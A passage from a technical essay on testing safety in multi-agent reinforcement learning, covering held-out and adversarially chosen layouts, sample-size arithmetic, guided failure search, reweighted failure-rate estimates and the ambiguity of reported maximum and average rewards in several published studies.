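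The choice of design can also change which algorithm looks best. Andreas and colleagues developed policy sketches, a method that gives the agent an outline of each task, and trained it on a new random map in every episode. When Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the method on their fixed maps, it couldn't solve even the simplest task. They believe this happened because consecutive episodes on one map are too similar for the method's learning rule, but they didn't test the explanation. The method may depend on varied layouts, so these results alone don't show that it fails in general.

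A held-out test needs layouts that don't appear in training. The simplest way to separate the two sets is to reserve ranges of layout seeds, for example 0 to 999 for training and 1,000 to 1,299 for testing, and then check for duplicates, including mirror images and rotations. Layouts used to choose between checkpoints should form a third set, for the same reason that selection episodes shouldn't be reused as test episodes.

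Drawing a new layout for every training episode doesn't guarantee that the test layouts are new. A generator that places only one agent and one shelter on a 10 × 10 grid can produce 9,900 layouts. Over 100,000 training episodes, the agent would see each of them about ten times on average, leaving practically no unseen layouts for testing.

Reporting results on the training layouts alongside those on the held-out ones helps explain why a team does badly on the held-out ones. If it also does badly on the training layouts, it hasn't learned the task, but if it does well on them, what it learned depends on details of those layouts.

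### How many layouts are enough

Suppose a team fails on 10% of the layouts a generator produces. The chance that five independent draws include none of these layouts is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so a test on five layouts is more likely than not to find no problem. With thirty draws, the chance falls to $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. In general, if the team fails on a fraction $p$ of layouts, the chance that $n$ draws include none of them is $(1-p)^n$.

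| Share of layouts that cause failure | Chance that 5 draws miss them all | Chance that 30 draws miss them all | Draws needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 299 |

Running more episodes on the same layouts doesn't solve this problem. Say a tester draws $L$ layouts and runs $m$ episodes on each. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the violation rate from one layout to another, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance between episodes on a single layout. The variance of the estimated violation rate is then

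$$\frac{\tau^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Lm}.$$

Extra episodes per layout reduce only the part with $\sigma^2$. A thousand episodes on five layouts are still a sample of five layouts.

How much this matters depends on how violations are distributed across layouts. A violation rate of 5% could mean that the team has a 5% chance of a violation on every layout, or that it always commits one on a twentieth of layouts and never on the rest. In the first case, a thousand episodes over five layouts estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. In the second, the standard error is 9.7 points, and the tester has a 77% chance of measuring 0% and a 20% chance of measuring 20%, but can't measure the correct rate of 5%.

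With one episode on each of a thousand layouts, the standard error is 0.7 points in both cases. So if new layouts are easy to generate, the best way to estimate the average is to use a new one for every episode. But single episodes can't show whether the violations are concentrated in certain layouts. To find out, the tester can rerun the layouts where a violation occurred. If the risk is 5% everywhere, about one in twenty of these reruns will contain a violation, whereas if some layouts always cause failure, every rerun will.

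The right response to an average violation rate of 5% depends on how the violations are spread across warehouses. If every warehouse has a 5% risk per episode, then no warehouse is safe and the policy needs more work. If one warehouse in twenty always has violations, a short trial in each building would identify the unsafe ones, and the owner could rearrange their shelves or keep the robots out.

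Repeating training runs doesn't increase the number of layouts tested. The 2018 shelter experiment had fifteen runs per algorithm on random maps, but only five maps. Toro Icarte and colleagues drew their learning curves with a shaded band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If the band describes the fifteen runs, an algorithm could fail in all three runs on one map without the band showing it, because those runs are only 20% of the total and the band leaves out the lowest 25%. The average would fall, but a reader couldn't tell that one map was responsible. Publishing a separate result for each layout avoids this problem and takes little space when there are only five.

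### A car on changed layouts

A large experiment on a single agent shows how much a change of layout can matter. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for testing a finished policy whose workings the tester can't inspect. In one of their tasks, from Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated car has to reach a goal while keeping its cost down. They trained four policies for this task, using PPO, TRPO and a Lagrangian version of each. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore costs. The Lagrangian versions add a penalty that adjusts during training to keep the average cost near a limit.

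GS and colleagues then froze the policies and ran each one for 10,000 episodes at three levels of layout change, which they call nominal, mild and hard. They counted an episode as a safety failure if its total cost exceeded 100. They also recorded whether the car failed at the task itself. These are their results without any added noise in the car's sensors or controls:

| Policy | Safety failures: nominal | Mild | Hard | Task failures: nominal | Mild | Hard |
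|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5% | 90.9% | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TRPO | 19.7% | 94.6% | 67.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.7% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 10.1% | 61.6% | 45.7% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Under the mild changes, the PPO car's safety failure rate rose from 19.5% to 90.9%, yet it never failed the task. A test of task completion alone would have shown perfect transfer. The PPO-Lagrangian car exceeded the cost budget even less often than before, but it failed the task in most episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian held up best, though its share of episodes with a safety or task failure still rose from 4.6% to 18.9%.

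Changes to the car's physics had a much smaller effect. When GS and colleagues varied its mass and friction by up to 25% in either direction, the PPO policy's safety failure rate stayed between 18.2% and 21.6%. Delaying each action by five time steps lowered the rate to 12.4%. A tester who varied only the physics would have missed the policy's most serious weakness.

All four policies had more failures on the mild layouts than on the hard ones. This is difficult to interpret because GS and colleagues don't define the levels where they describe the experiment. The mild setting might happen to put hazards on the car's usual routes, or the hard setting might make the task harder in a way that has little to do with hazards. Knowing which objects moved, and how far, might settle the question.

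GS and colleagues trained each policy from a single seed, so the 90.9% is a result for one trained car, not for PPO in general. The similar result for TRPO makes a fluke less likely, but it also comes from only one policy. The 10,000 episodes give a precise estimate if each had a new layout, but GS and colleagues don't specify this in their description of the layout experiment. If the episodes shared a small number of layouts, the estimate is less precise than it appears.

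### A safety layer on different roads

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the main task, a simulated car merges into traffic. A safety layer forecasts how traffic conditions will change, predicts how much room the car will have, and rejects manoeuvres that would leave too little. If no manoeuvre is acceptable, it takes a cautious action such as braking. Tomashevskiy compared cars with and without the layer on the merging road and on three held-out layouts: a highway, an intersection and a racetrack.

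The layer cut the collision rate from 6.18% to 0.49% at the intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on the racetrack, averaged over two learning algorithms and five rates of change in the traffic conditions. The reported highway rate fell from 11.76% to 0.34%, but these two numbers exactly match the average of Tomashevskiy's detailed results for the merging road, so the table may have the two roads swapped. If so, the highway figures would be 14.76% and 1.88%, still a reduction of 87%.

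There is only weak evidence that a safety layer transfers to new layouts better than a policy that learned to be safe in training. The idea is plausible, because the layer checks the car's surroundings before each action and doesn't rely only on what the car learned on familiar roads. But Tomashevskiy doesn't state explicitly that the cars on the held-out roads used policies from the merging task without further training. If the cars were retrained on each road, the experiment shows that the method works on several roads but doesn't test transfer to new ones.

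The results for the held-out roads also cover only collisions. The PPO-Lagrangian car in the other study shows that a policy can stay within its safety budget on new layouts while mostly failing at its task. Tomashevskiy reported reward on the merging road, where the layer reduced it only slightly or even increased it. The same figures for the other three roads would be useful.

The intersection and racetrack weren't especially dangerous either, since without the safety layer, cars crashed less often there than on the merging road. A person selected the three road types, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the method would fail across a wider distribution of roads. They do show that the layer can work on quite different road shapes, which is valuable, but testing on thirty random variations of one intersection would give an estimate of how often the method fails across layouts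 of that kind.

### What a test for teams would need

Both studies involve one learning agent. GS and colleagues leave teams to future work, and Tomashevskiy treats the other vehicles on the road as part of the environment. The 2024 shelter experiment trains a team but tests it in the same setting. None of these experiments measures how safe a team remains on layouts it hasn't seen.

The single-agent results are a poor substitute for multi-agent tests, because a team can learn conventions that depend on the layout. Suppose two robots train in a building with two doors, and robot 1 learns to take the left door and robot 2 the right. In a building with one door, both may head for it at the same time.

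Random layouts may also contain few situations in which the agents get in each other's way. If only 10% of layouts force two robots to give way to each other, and the robots collide in half of those and in no others, the average collision rate is 5%. That average makes the robots look much safer than they are when they have to coordinate. A designer can compute each robot's shortest route in advance, mark the layouts where the routes conflict, and report the collision rate for those separately.

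For the shelter task, a held-out test would take fairly few resources. The researcher could train ten teams from different seeds on layouts from one range, then run all ten on the same 300 held-out layouts. A problem that affects 1% of layouts would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that set. The results can be put in a table with one row per team and one column per layout. If one team fails on many layouts where the others succeed, its training run probably went badly. If all ten teams fail on the same layout, the researcher can use an exact search to check whether it has a safe plan. If it does, the algorithm has a weakness that more training seeds are unlikely to fix.

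## Testing on layouts chosen to be difficult

Random sampling can take a long time to produce the few layouts on which a team fails. Testers can instead select layouts that score highly on some measure of difficulty, or search for ones where a particular policy fails. Both kinds are called adversarial layouts. The meaning of a result on them depends mostly on the measure used, because a layout can be difficult for reasons that have little to do with safety.

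### The shelter task's selection rule

For the shelter task's grid world, Toro Icarte and colleagues generated 1,000 random maps and kept the five with the highest ratio of locally optimal to globally optimal solution length. The locally optimal solution completes each subtask in the fewest steps without considering what comes next, while the globally optimal solution completes the whole task in the fewest steps.

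A one-dimensional world is enough to show the difference. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 and has to take wood to a workbench at +6, with trees at −4 and +5. The locally optimal solution goes 4 steps left to the nearest tree and then 10 steps right to the workbench, for a total of 14. Going right takes 5 steps to the other tree and 1 more to the workbench, for a total of 6. The ratio is 14/6, or about 2.3.

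This reading assumes that the ratio is between numbers of steps, which Toro Icarte and colleagues don't state. It is the only sensible reading, because a high ratio of rewards would pick out the maps where the greedy plan does well. They also don't explain how they combined the ratios for a map's ten tasks into one number, so anyone reproducing the selection has to consult their source code.

Toro Icarte and colleagues said they used difficult layouts to find out how suboptimal hierarchical methods can be. When the high-level controller of such a method picks the subgoal "get wood", the low-level controller is rewarded for reaching any tree, so it learns to go to the nearest one. The high-level controller can't correct this because it can't specify which tree to go to. Two of the three algorithms they compared with their own, HRL-E and HRL-L, worked this way.

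Their own algorithm, LPOPL, learns a separate policy for each unfinished part of a task. Its policy for "get wood, then use the workbench" therefore accounts for the trip to the workbench when it chooses a tree. On the tasks without the night rule, LPOPL converged to the optimal solution while HRL-L converged to a worse one, and the gap was especially clear on the five selected maps.

The ratio may overstate the harm to HRL-E, which can choose subgoals in any order. On the line, it could choose the workbench first and pass the tree at +5 on the way. If stepping onto a tree's position collects the wood, HRL-E would finish in 6 steps. HRL-L considers only subgoals that advance the task, so it has to start with the wood and can't avoid the trap.

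### When the score can't detect the difficulty

A test on these maps is useful only if the score depends on the length of the route. Toro Icarte and colleagues used discounted reward, which does. With a reward of 1 for finishing and a discount of 0.9 for every step, the two routes on the line earn

$$0.9^{14} \approx 0.23 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^{6} \approx 0.53.$$

If completing the task earns a flat +1, both routes get the same score. A greedy algorithm then loses no points on the layouts meant to expose its weakness, unless the longer route exceeds a time limit.

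Even with discounting, the ratio is an imperfect guide to how much a greedy algorithm loses, because the loss depends on the number of extra steps. If the greedy route takes 3 steps and the best one takes 1, the ratio is 3, but the greedy agent earns $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the best possible reward. If the routes take 40 and 30 steps, the ratio is 1.33, but the greedy agent earns $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the best reward. The selection rule would pick the first layout over the second, even though the greedy agent loses less there.

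### Neither danger nor coordination

The ratio also has no term for the night rule. A ratio tends to be high when its denominator is small, so choosing layouts by this ratio favours those with short best routes. On the line, the best route takes 6 steps. With the 2018 clock, an agent that starts at noon and follows that route finishes at 6 pm, three hours before dark, so the night rule doesn't affect it. In the layout where the best route takes 30 steps, even a perfect agent has to get through a night, but that layout is unlikely to be chosen because its ratio is low.

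A greedy agent on the line would need until 2 am, so it would have to take a detour to the shelter or break the rule. Agents can therefore commit violations on the selected maps. However, these violations might come from poor route planning rather than disregard for safety, and a score that combines the two can't distinguish between them.

The ratio was designed for one agent, and a second agent can remove the difficulty. If another agent starts on the line at +6, next to the right-hand tree, it collects the wood and returns to the workbench in 2 steps. This is both the greedy plan and the best one, so the ratio drops from 2.3 to 1. In other layouts, a second agent creates difficulties that a single-agent ratio can't measure, such as when two agents try to use the same narrow passage.

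It therefore matters whether the later studies recalculated the ratio for teams. León and Belardinelli didn't need to, because they used one of the random maps from 2018 and no adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues used adversarial maps, which they say are designed to test how effectively the agents collaborate. They also define an adversarial map as the one with the highest ratio among 1,000 random maps, but don't mention recalculating the ratio for two agents. If they used the single-agent ratio, a high score on these maps is weak evidence of good collaboration.

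Recalculating it would be practical. One version would send the nearest agent to each subtask in turn, count the steps, and divide by the length of the best joint plan. An exact search for two agents that ignores the clock covers only about 1.6 million combinations on a 400-cell grid, so a computer could repeat it for all 1,000 maps. The result would still measure wasted steps rather than danger.

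### How the algorithms' scores changed

Liu and colleagues compared their hierarchical algorithm, MHLRS, with three others on both types of map. FALCON is also hierarchical and has a commander that gives orders to units. I-LPOPL and I-DQN-L come from León and Belardinelli, and in both of them each agent learns independently without a hierarchy. In the sequential tasks, the agents have to complete the subtasks in a fixed order, while the interleaved tasks drop any unnecessary ordering. These are the average rewards:

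| Algorithm | Sequential: random | Sequential: adversarial | Interleaved: random | Interleaved: adversarial | With shelter rule: random | With shelter rule: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHLRS | 3.81 | 3.11 | 4.71 | 4.11 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| FALCON | −4.66 | −7.59 | −4.54 | −7.00 | −0.78 | −0.96 |
| I-LPOPL | −7.57 | −6.48 | −6.52 | −5.97 | −5.78 | −5.54 |
| I-DQN-L | −8.07 | −8.34 | −7.48 | −8.12 | −7.18 | −7.09 |

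Each of the ten tasks counts +1 if the team completes it and −1 if it doesn't, so an average reward of $r$ corresponds to $(10 + r)/2$ completed tasks. In the sequential tasks, FALCON fell from about 2.7 completed tasks on the random maps to 1.2 on the adversarial ones, while I-LPOPL rose from 1.2 to 1.8. The two algorithms also swapped places in the interleaved tasks. MHLRS came first on both types of map in all three experiments.

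FALCON's performance fell, as expected on maps chosen to expose weaknesses in hierarchical methods. But MHLRS, which is also hierarchical and has a separate subgoal for each event in the task, lost only about a third of a task. Greedy route planning could explain FALCON's result only if the longer routes made it run out of time, because the scoring gives a slow success the same +1 as a fast one. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it ran out of time.

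I-LPOPL's improvement is harder to explain. The adversarial maps may have shorter best routes, which would make them easier for an algorithm that fails most tasks. Readers could check this if the paper gave the length of the best solution for each map. The difference could also be due to chance, as each algorithm had only three training runs per map. There may also be a misprint, because the paper gives −6.48 as both the maximum and the average reward of I-LPOPL on these maps, which is possible only if every test gave the same result. However, I-LPOPL's average was also higher on the adversarial maps in the other two experiments, by 0.55 and 0.24, so the direction of the difference is probably right.

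With the shelter rule in force, no algorithm's average differed by more than 0.24, or about an eighth of a task, between the two types of map. The adversarial maps were therefore hardly more difficult than the random ones in the only experiment about safety, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a team would cope with dangerous layouts.

### Selecting for safety and coordination

A rule for selecting safety tests could start from the safety constraint. The two criteria below are proposals that none of the three shelter studies used.

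One option is to choose the layouts where the best possible reward falls the most when the designer imposes the rule:

$$\text{loss}(\ell) = R_{\text{free}}(\ell) - R_{\text{safe}}(\ell),$$

where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the highest reward that any joint policy can earn on layout $\ell$ without the rule, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest that it can earn while obeying it. In these layouts, a team has the most to gain by breaking the rule. For the bed-making agent, whose best plan grew from 16 steps to 28 under the night rule, the loss is $0.9^{16} - 0.9^{28} \approx 0.13$. For the agent on the line, the loss is zero, because the best route ends before dark.

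The designer has to remove unsolvable layouts first. If no safe plan exists, $R_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, so the layout gets a high loss and may top the list even though no algorithm could pass it. Discounting also makes the loss small for any long task, so a designer who wants to include such tasks can count extra steps instead. In a small grid world, a planner can compute both values exactly, so the criterion doesn't depend on any learning algorithm.

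This criterion finds layouts where a team benefits from breaking the rule, but it misses those where a team is likely to break it by accident. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor may have nothing to gain from a collision and still collide. To find such layouts, the designer can compute each robot's shortest route as if it were alone, then find the fastest joint plan without collisions. If the slower robot needs 10 steps alone and the joint plan takes 16, the layout scores 6. An open hall scores 0. The simplest layout with a high score is a corridor that only one robot can pass safely at a time, with the robots starting at opposite ends. Changing the corridor's length varies how long one robot has to wait.

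There is good evidence that ordinary layouts can hide a failure to cooperate. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) compares layouts that two agents can solve independently with layouts that require them to work together. Each is a 5 × 5 grid with one laser, and both agents have to reach an exit. After training on 500 layouts, both agents reached an exit in an average of 70.2% of episodes on new independent layouts and 0.1% on new cooperative ones, across several algorithms.

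The exit rate is a less demanding measure because it counts each agent separately. It was 29.4% on the cooperative layouts, but almost all of these exits came from episodes in which only one agent escaped. Calculating from the two rates, this happened in about 59% of episodes. Someone who looked only at the exit rate might think the agents were making reasonable progress towards cooperation, when they had almost never achieved it.

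More varied training helped but didn't solve the problem. When the number of training layouts rose from 1 to 500, joint success on independent test layouts improved from 8.2% to 70.2%. On cooperative layouts, the difference in exit rate between training and test layouts shrank from 50.5 to 2.1 percentage points. *Certifying cooperation* attributes this mainly to worse performance on the training layouts, so the small gap is not in itself evidence of good generalisation.

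Another way to make a layout difficult is to keep its geometry similar to that of the training layouts but require the team to divide roles differently. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses held-out layouts of this kind to test agents that are meant to adapt to new partners from recent experience, without further training. The agents failed to adapt, and the paper concludes that they rely heavily on memorised features of the training layouts. This seems plausible, but their teammates were also new, which may explain some of the failures. Running the same layouts with familiar partners would separate the two causes.

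### Searching for a trained policy's failures

All of these criteria rank layouts without reference to a particular policy. If a trained policy is available, the tester can search directly for situations where it fails.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied adversarial testing, which was already well established, to agents that rarely fail. Most earlier methods needed either expert knowledge or a detailed signal of how close the agent had come to failing. A crash that happens once in 100,000 episodes provides almost no such signal, since nearly every test ends without a crash.

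An agent fails often early in training, and these failures are likely to resemble those of the final version. Uesato and colleagues therefore recorded the starting conditions and outcomes of training episodes and used them to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the final agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. Drawing a starting condition and making a prediction takes little computation compared with running an episode, so they could screen 1,000 candidates for every episode they ran in one experiment and 10,000 in another.

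They tested the method in two simulators. In the first, a car drives round randomly shaped tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, a humanoid robot starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls over. They trained five agents for each, and the medians were:

| | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Car: episodes needed to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes needed to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |

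The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than that for a 95% chance of finding one failure, so a tester with an ordinary budget would probably have concluded that the robot never fell. Random testing took an average of 77 hours of computing time to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

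The predictor also helped to choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training and tried to identify the most reliable. Random testing recorded no failures for 36 of the 50, so it gave no basis for choosing between them. Tests guided by the predictor found one that was more than three times as reliable as the random tests' choice. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so the last checkpoint wasn't necessarily the safest.

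The main assumption, that early and late versions fail in related ways, could be less reliable for teams. Two robots may collide early in training because they steer badly, and later because each has learned to proceed as if the other will give way. A predictor trained mostly on the early collisions might give a low score to the layouts that cause the later ones. Uesato and colleagues tested only single agents, so it isn't known how much this would matter.

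### Searches for teams

Later researchers have extended the idea to teams. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that generates varied situations in which trained multi-agent policies make strategic mistakes. It uses simulated football, where players must coordinate with teammates while competing against another team. The variety is useful because a search that keeps only the worst situations can return many versions of the same mistake. MADRID looks for strategic mistakes rather than safety violations, but a tester could run a similar search for collisions.

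*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about failures within a cooperative team. This is closer to what safety testers need, because when two teammates collide, the failure can't be attributed to an opponent.

Others generate difficult environments for training. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model designs training problems for a second model, which plans routes for several agents on a grid. After each round, the first model receives a breakdown of the failures and writes the settings for the next round. The breakdown has separate categories for collisions between agents, collisions with obstacles, and failures to reach the goal. Two agents collide if they enter the same cell or swap places. Testers could use the same categories, because layouts that cause collisions call for a different remedy from layouts that keep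 agents from reaching the goal.

Once failures on certain layouts have influenced training, those layouts are no longer held out, so testing whether the problem is gone requires a new search against the retrained team. *From Trainee to Trainer* also makes its test harder by training the model only on problems with two agents and then testing it with three, four or five. Training on known failures doesn't directly cover this kind of difficulty.

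Testers can vary the agents' observations as well as the layout. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that disturbed observations could raise a six-agent team's safety cost from 0.0 to 21.4 while its reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6.

### What a failure or a pass establishes

When a search finds a layout where two robots collide, the tester should check that the layout has a safe solution and belongs to the class of environments that the claim covers before counting the failure against the policy. A search that can place obstacles anywhere may find only warehouses that nobody would build. Uesato and colleagues drew their candidates from the same distribution that they used for ordinary testing, so the failures they found could also have come up there by chance.

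If the robots collide in even one layout, they break a rule that they must never touch each other, but they can still meet a limit on expected cost over all layouts if such layouts are rare. The failure is worth reporting in either case, because a real warehouse might have that layout.

A pass is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this search, with this budget, found no failures. Even a reasonable search can miss them. As a simpler alternative to their predictor, Uesato and colleagues reran the starting conditions that had led to failures during training. This often worked much better than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoids, which did still fall, because that robot had learned to handle the old cases without becoming safe in general.

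A tester can partly check how good a search is by running it on a team with a known weakness, such as an early checkpoint that collides in 1% of layouts. If the search can't find those collisions, then finding none in the final team is little evidence of safety. Finding them is encouraging but not conclusive, since the final team may fail in other ways. A separate test on random layouts is useful because it gives a bound that doesn't depend on the quality of the search.

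Layouts found by searching for algorithm A's failures are difficult for A by construction, which can bias comparisons with other algorithms. If algorithm B does better on them, this may be only because nobody searched for B's failures. A fair comparison gives each algorithm its own search with the same budget, or tests both on the combined set of layouts. The 2018 maps have a milder form of this problem, because the selection rule targets a known weakness of two of the compared algorithms. Toro Icarte and colleagues were open about this and also reported results on random maps.

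The failure rate on selected layouts also differs from the rate a user should expect in practice. Suppose 1% of the layouts from a generator contain a narrow doorway, and a team fails in 40% of episodes with a doorway and 0.2% of those without. A tester who wants to study doorways runs 500 episodes of each kind and sees 200 failures with doorways and 1 without. The raw failure rate is 20.1%, but on the generator's mix of layouts it would be about 0.6%.

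The tester can recover the lower figure by reweighting. Let $P(\ell)$ be the probability that the generator produces layout $\ell$, and $Q(\ell)$ the probability that the tester selects it. If $c_t$ is 1 when episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(\ell_t)}{Q(\ell_t)} \, c_t.$$

Doorway layouts make up 1% of the generator's output and 50% of the test, so each doorway failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each failure elsewhere has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With 200 doorway failures and 1 failure elsewhere, the weighted total is $200 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 1.98 = 5.98$. Dividing by 1,000 episodes gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.6% on the generator's output.

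Uesato and colleagues used this method to estimate failure rates. They selected starting conditions more often if the predictor gave them a high risk of failure, then corrected the estimate for this selection. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, they needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing.

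Estimating a failure rate is harder than finding a single failure, because the test has to include every kind of situation in which the agent can fail. If the predictor wrongly scores some of these situations as safe, the tester will rarely select them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally the tester will select one and the agent will fail, and that failure will be weighted so heavily that the estimate is far too high.

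The estimate also requires $Q(\ell)$ to be above zero wherever a failure is possible. The shelter task's selection rule doesn't meet this condition, because it keeps the top five of 1,000 maps and gives the other 995 no chance of selection. No weighting can correct for their absence. A team that fails on all five maps could have a failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 100% over the full 1,000, and a team that passes all five could have a rate anywhere from 0% to 99.5%.

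This is easy to fix by adding a random sample of the remaining maps. Say the team fails on all five adversarial maps and on 2 of 100 random maps from the other 995. The estimated failure rate over all 1,000 maps is then

$$0.005 \times 1 + 0.995 \times 0.02 \approx 2.5\%.$$

Reporting both rates and this weighted average gives readers an example of what goes wrong and an estimate of how often.

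## Choosing between maximum and average reward

An experiment can easily produce thousands of scores, one for each episode at every checkpoint, in every training run and on every layout. Researchers have to reduce these to a few numbers, commonly the maximum reward and the average reward. Both terms are ambiguous unless the researcher states whether they are taken over episodes, checkpoints, runs or layouts.

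### Five results from one experiment

Suppose a researcher trains a team three times and tests each run at three checkpoints. Each score is the sum of ten tasks, each worth +1 or −1, as in the 2024 shelter study.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Run B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Run C | −2 | 4 | 10 |

The researcher could publish any of three numbers as the maximum reward. The highest single score is 10. The average of the three runs' best scores is 8. Averaging the runs at each checkpoint and then taking the best checkpoint gives 6. These three versions can never come out in a different order, because

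$$\max_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_r x_{r,t} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_r \max_t x_{r,t} \;\le\; \max_{r,t} x_{r,t},$$

where $x_{r,t}$ is the score of run $r$ at checkpoint $t$ and $n$ is the number of runs. The average reward is ambiguous too. It is 4.2 over all nine scores but 5.3 at the last checkpoint.

Each score may summarise several episodes. A score taken from the best episode mostly measures luck. A maximum over layouts has a similar problem, since it tends to pick out the easiest layout.

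An average over layouts depends on which ones the researcher includes. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, using a popular set of team combat scenarios based on StarCraft. They reanalysed published results for 14 scenarios and confirmed the original finding that the algorithm QMIX was better than VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard scenarios, a typical selection in the literature, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN seemed to learn faster. A researcher who chooses scenarios after seeing the results can therefore influence which algorithm wins.

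### The best moment, the whole of training and the end

For MHLRS, their hierarchical algorithm for the shelter task's grid world, Liu and colleagues report both numbers. They define the maximum reward as the highest reward during training, and the average reward as the sum of all test rewards divided by the number of tests. These are the results on the adversarial maps, without the shelter rule:

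| Algorithm | Sequential: maximum | Sequential: average | Interleaved: maximum | Interleaved: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHLRS | 8.0 | 3.11 | 9.0 | 4.11 |
| FALCON | −3.68 | −7.59 | −3.61 | −7.00 |
| I-LPOPL | −6.48 | −6.48 | −5.27 | −5.97 |
| I-DQN-L | −7.83 | −8.34 | −7.14 | −8.12 |

Liu and colleagues also report that the reward of MHLRS on the sequential tasks eventually converges to 5.0. The same algorithm on the same set of maps therefore has three different results, equivalent to completing 9 out of 10 tasks at its peak, about 6.6 on average over training, and 7.5 at the end.

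The 8.0 is useful for judging whether MHLRS can ever produce a good team. The 5.0 is more useful to someone who plans to train a team for the same length of time and use the result. The 3.11 matters most when the team has to do useful work while it learns, because it includes every bad test during training.

An average over training combines how fast an algorithm learns with how good it becomes. If a team failed every task in the first 12.6% of tests and scored 5.0 in all the others, its average would be

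$$0.126 \times (-10) + 0.874 \times 5 \approx 3.11.$$

Training this team for twice as long would raise the average to about 4.06 without improving the final policy. Such averages are comparable only between algorithms trained for the same number of steps.

The maximum and average together don't determine the final score. A team that completed nine tasks for the first 73% of training and then lost everything it had learned would also have a maximum of 8 and an average of about 3.11, but its final score would be −10. The remark about convergence to 5.0 is therefore useful and belongs in the table with the other two numbers.

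The choice of measure also affects the ranking. FALCON comes second on both sets of adversarial tasks by maximum reward but third by average reward. Liu and colleagues note that its rewards fluctuated a lot on the random maps. If they also fluctuated on the adversarial tasks, FALCON may have reached a few high rewards in a generally poor training run.

MHLRS ranks first by either measure, with a lead of at least eight points on these maps. On the random maps, its maximum was 8.02 for the sequential tasks and 10.0 for the interleaved ones. Removing the unnecessary ordering raised its average by 0.9 on the random maps and 1.0 on the adversarial ones, or about half a task, although Liu and colleagues had expected a fixed order of subtasks to make learning easier by guiding the agents. The other three algorithms also improved. Removing the extra ordering allows shorter solutions, and in the 2018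 version, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that it raised the best possible discounted reward by 8%. Under the 2024 scoring, which ignores speed, shorter solutions could help a team only by letting it finish more tasks.

### Scores that ten tasks can't produce

A team that completes $k$ of the ten tasks scores $2k - 10$, which is always an even number. A single test can therefore score 8 or 10, but not the 9.0 or 8.02 that Liu and colleagues report as maxima. Either these maxima are averages over several tests, or the reward includes something besides the +1 and −1.

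Averaging over the three runs on a map isn't enough to explain the values 9 and 8.02. The average of three even numbers is a multiple of 2/3, so the closest possible values to 9 are 8.67 and 9.33. An average of 8.02 would need at least 80 scores, because with fewer, one extra completed task moves the average by more than 0.025. If there were five maps, as in 2018, three runs on each would give only 15 scores at each checkpoint. Liu and colleagues may have smoothed the curve over many successive tests before taking its maximum, but they don't mention doing so.

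The other possibility is that the scores include reward shaping, an extra training signal that encourages the agents to cooperate. MHLRS assigns each agent a value after it acts and adds

$$V_{\min} - \gamma V_{\max}$$

to the reward, where $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of these values and $\gamma$ is typically 0.9. If both agents had a value of 0.2, the extra term would be $0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, which would turn a score of 8 into 8.02. But Liu and colleagues write that the term is usually negative, and their description of the scoring mentions only +1 and −1.

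How impressive the results are depends on which explanation is correct. If the maximum of 10.0 on the interleaved tasks comes from a single test, one team completed all ten tasks once. If it is an average of plain task scores, every test in that average was perfect, which is a much stronger result. If it includes shaping terms, it is possible that no team completed all ten tasks.

The maxima also differ between tables for the same algorithm. On the sequential tasks with adversarial maps, MHLRS has a maximum of 8.0 in the main comparison and 8.01 in the ablation table. Under the shelter rule, the maxima are 2.12 and 3.99, respectively. The averages agree to two decimals in both cases, which suggests that the tables use the same runs and that the maxima contain a misprint or were calculated differently.

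Researchers can avoid these problems by publishing the number of tasks completed in each test and keeping any shaped training reward separate. Readers can then compute the maximum or average they need.

### Why a maximum favours noisy algorithms

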